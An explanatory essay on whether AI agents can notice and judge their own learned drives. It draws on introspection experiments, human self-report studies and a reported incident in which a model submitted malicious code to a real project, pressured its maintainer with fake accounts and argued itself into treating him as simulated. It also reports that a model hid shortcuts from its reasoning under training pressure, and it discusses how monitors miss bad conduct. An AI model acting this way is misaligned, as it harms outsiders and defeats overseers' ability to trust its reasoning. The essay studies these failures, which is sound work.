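The robot's check depends on its planner, which may misread what it finds. Suppose that at a site without working coils the check wrongly reports coils 5% of the time, perhaps because the planner sees metal plates in the floor and does not know that they are switched off. The robot then skips a detour it needed and runs flat. The average cost of checking rises to

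1 + p × (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30) = 1 + 3.4p

The robot should now skip the check and follow the drive whenever p is above about 0.29, compared with 0.5 for a perfect check. Even a fairly accurate check can therefore be worse than following the drive without one. A planner that does not account for its own error rate will still use 0.5 as the limit, and when p is between 0.29 and 0.5 it will spend a minute on a check that leaves the robot worse off on average.

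## Whether an agent can know its own drives

A planner can allow for mistakes in its checks if it knows how often it makes them. To judge a drive, the agent also has to notice that the drive is influencing it and know what training rewarded when the drive formed. Its judgement then has to change what it does. An agent may manage some of these steps and fail at others.

### Noticing a drive

Language models can sometimes describe habits that nobody told them they had. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained some copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about money in which the sample answers always took the bigger gamble, and other copies on safe choices. The training data never commented on the pattern. When asked for one word to describe their attitude to risk, the copies trained on gambles gave answers such as "bold", and the others gave answers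 such as "cautious". Another copy learned to write insecure code, also without any comment in the training data, and stated that its code was insecure.

The models had no examples of their own behaviour to read as they answered. But a model can describe its habits accurately without observing them. Training on gambles could strengthen everything in the network connected with boldness, including its choices and the words it uses about itself. Its choices and its self-description would then agree because they share a cause, and later training that changed only the choices could leave the description out of date.

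*Looking Inward* (2024) describes a test for something closer to self-observation. Researchers trained one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical prompts, and trained other models on the same data to predict the first model's responses. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the others did, and when the researchers changed its behaviour, its predictions changed too. This suggests it had information about itself that the others could not get from the data, although the method worked only for simple tasks.

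A learned drive is harder to report than a general taste for risk because it depends on a cue. Betley and colleagues also trained models to behave unusually only when the prompt contained a trigger. These models could sometimes report that they had a hidden dependence, even when the trigger was absent, but by default they could not name the trigger. A maze agent in this position would know that something occasionally sends it off course, but not that the cause is the sight of a key, so it could not watch for keys.

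Other experiments test whether a model notices a thought planted in it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first released in October 2025, used a method called concept injection. The experimenter finds the pattern of network activity that represents a concept, adds it while the model processes an unrelated prompt, and asks whether the model detects an injected thought. Because the experimenter chose the concept, they can check the model's report against it.

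Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection in about 20% of trials, according to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, and less sophisticated models did much worse. Without an injection, the released Claude models almost never reported one, though some models that lacked the usual final training often did. In successful trials, the model could detect the injection before it had written anything related to the concept, so it was not inferring the injection from its own text.

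With rates like these, a report is informative but silence is not. Suppose a drive is at work in 10% of situations, and the agent notices it 20% of the time and gives a false alarm 1% of the time. Then

P(drive | report) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.009) ≈ 69%

P(drive | no report) = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.891) ≈ 8%

An agent that looks inward and finds nothing should lower its estimate only from 10% to 8%.

Later work has reproduced the effect in open models and made it harder to interpret. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a replication in Qwen-32B that examined both the model's answers and the probabilities behind them. Signs of an injection grew weaker in the network's last layers and depended on the prompt, so a network may contain more information about itself than its answers reveal. The prompt can also help the model a lot. The one in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the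 model that the researcher can inject thoughts and asks whether it detects one, a warning that an agent influenced by a drive usually doesn't get.

*Latent Introspection* also discusses the criticism that models which pass the test cannot reliably tell a change to their internal activity from a matching change to their input. They may be detecting an anomaly without identifying its source. Some open models detect an injection but cannot identify the concept, and guess a common, concrete word such as "apple". This limits what the experiments imply about drives, because a drive that has been in the weights since training is part of the network's normal activity. A mechanism that detects anomalies could therefore pick up an injected concept but miss such a drive.

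### People's explanations of themselves

People also give confident accounts of their own behaviour that turn out to be wrong. The best-known evidence is in the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers compared a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. The shoppers said they had chosen on quality. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested that it had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

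In another study, people who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They tended to say they named it because it was the best-known brand or because their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the causes of their behaviour and instead rely on common ideas about what would cause it. Observers who had only heard about the situations gave much the same explanations as the participants.

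Critics such as Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that the questions were unfair because each participant experienced only one version of an experiment, while the researchers could compare many people. A shopper who saw one row of stockings had little chance of discovering an effect of position. The effect may also have been indirect. If shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and favoured the latest pair that seemed good enough, they did choose by apparent quality, and position mattered only because it set the order.

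The method of questioning also affects how accurately people report on themselves. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report quite accurately on what they are attending to at the time, but much less accurately when later asked for causes. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues tested a more careful method in 2013. They asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly handed them the one they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. About a third noticed the switch, compared with about 80% when an interviewer first helped them recall the moment of choosing in detail.

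When Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into Claude's answer, Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the matching concept into Claude's earlier activity, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it. The injection changed Claude's response, so Claude was apparently checking something about its earlier state, even though it made up the reason.

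### Where a drive came from

An agent that notices a drive still needs to find out what training rewarded, because the drive is likely to work only where the same regularity holds. The agent's present behaviour may not reveal this. For example, the warehouse robot may visit the charger because robots in training ran out of power if they skipped the trip, or because the best packages appeared beside the charger late in each shift, when batteries happened to be low. Either history would produce the same detour, so the robot could not tell which is true by watching itself. Simulating other battery levels would not help, because a half-empty battery triggers the detour under both histories.

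Training records could settle the question. Suppose robots in training sometimes reached the charger with nearly full batteries. If the trips paid off by preventing flat batteries, perhaps 10% of these visits would have led to high reward. If they paid off because of the packages, perhaps 70% would have. The log contains four such visits, and three of them led to high reward. The evidence favours the packages by a ratio of

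(0.7³ × 0.3) / (0.1³ × 0.9) ≈ 114

A robot that had considered the two histories equally likely should now be about 99% sure that packages were the reason for the trip. It should then find out where the packages are at its new site. The charging coils under the floor don't affect whether that reason still holds.

Developers can investigate further than the robot can. Snapshots saved during training show when a drive appeared and what the agent was doing shortly before. Developers can also retrain a copy without the suspected episodes to see whether the drive still forms, though this is expensive for a large model. Even complete records show only what earned reward, not which of its features the network learned to respond to. With Brown and Young's red crosses, for example, the records would not show whether the network had learned to respond to their shape.

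A deployed language model normally has no such records. If a user asks why it behaves in some way, it may rely on what it has read about AI training, much as the people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies relied on common ideas about shopping. Outside investigators can face the same difficulty. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the UK AI Security Institute's analysis of the incident in its own tests, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) suspect that training favoured finishing tasks over other considerations. They call their evidence relatively indirect because they lacked information about the training.

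### From judgement to action

Even an accurate judgement is useless if it does not affect behaviour. In the institute's incident, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project during a break-in exercise, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. It referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise.

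Järviniemi and colleagues reconstructed the moment before the attack. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier steps. They edited this summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue the task in a simulation for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and whether an attack would fall within the exercise.

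With about four additions, the model answered more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition therefore affected its actions far more than evidence that, by its own answers, made the attack wrong. Evidence is not always this weak. In Anthropic's study of the PyPI incident, a plain statement that the system was live stopped the model from using its original route.

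Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. However, the size of the gap between their answers and their behavior depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap.

One explanation is that the model judges the attack to be wrong while it works, but its drive to finish the task is stronger. Often, though, the model may not make that judgement at all. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Calling an attack harmful may itself be a learned response, triggered by a direct question but not by a long technical task. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that alignment training may have carried over less well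 to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

If that is right, it might help to make an agent ask itself the question before any step that affects outsiders. But its answers may become less reliable as the task goes on. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 later in the task, it was more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 8% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because it usually stated that its tools were returning invented results. When they held back, Mythos 5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

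Opus 5's judgement seems to govern its actions, but the newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that they were taking an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, yet when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test 45% of the time. Here too, the model could often reach a conclusion on request that it had not reached while working.

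#### When training acts on the reasoning

These studies rely heavily on what models write while they reason, and training can weaken the link between that writing and behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

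If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. About 11 of the original 100 went unmentioned, compared with about 46 of the later 126. Unmentioned shortcuts therefore roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused more shortcuts to go unmentioned.

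After training like this, an agent's reasoning would contain fewer signs of its drives, even though the drives had not weakened. The agent would therefore be less likely to discover them by rereading its reasoning.

### A judge with the same training

Training produces both an agent's drives and the faculty it uses to judge them. If training favoured finishing tasks, it may have affected how the agent weighs evidence as well as how it acts. The agent could check its judgement with another faculty, but training produced that one too, so the same doubt applies to every further check.

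Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of such a bias. They listed 15 kinds of argument about the maintainer that they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file was not evidence either way. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

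All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. They call this motivated reasoning. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence for this than the comparison between models. The maintainer was real, so a model that had made an honest mistake would also have had mostly bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. But Anthropic found the same tendency in its own incidents, where Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

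An imperfect check is enough to deal with the regress if it goes wrong in different cases from the drive. Suppose a drive prompts the wrong action 20% of the time. In half of those cases, the agent's judgement shares the drive's bias and always approves the action. In the other half, each self-check independently misses the error 10% of the time. The agent could also ask for an outside check, which misses 30% of errors but does not share the bias.

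| Checks | Wrong actions that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One self-check | 11% |
| Three self-checks | Just over 10% |
| One self-check and one outside check | 3.3% |

At least 10% of the agent's actions will still be wrong, however often it repeats its self-check. A single, rather careless outside check removes most of these errors. For the robot, the check could be a voltmeter independent of its battery gauge, or a count of deliveries kept by someone else. For a model that writes software, it could be tests that the model cannot alter.

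Independence is harder to arrange than the example suggests. A second language model may share the first one's bias, since every model Järviniemi and colleagues tested gave some invalid arguments about the maintainer. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can also accept its bad arguments. The researchers note that an Anthropic monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in the company's own incident, because the model's reasoning included a faulty justification for it. A monitor that compared the model's actions with the limits of its task would not depend on such justifications.

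Outside feedback can lose its independence if developers also use it as a training signal. The agent may then learn to satisfy the check without correcting the behaviour. In Google's run, for example, the model learned to mention shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them. Developers who want to know whether a drive has changed need to keep some of their checks out of training, even if those checks would make good rewards.
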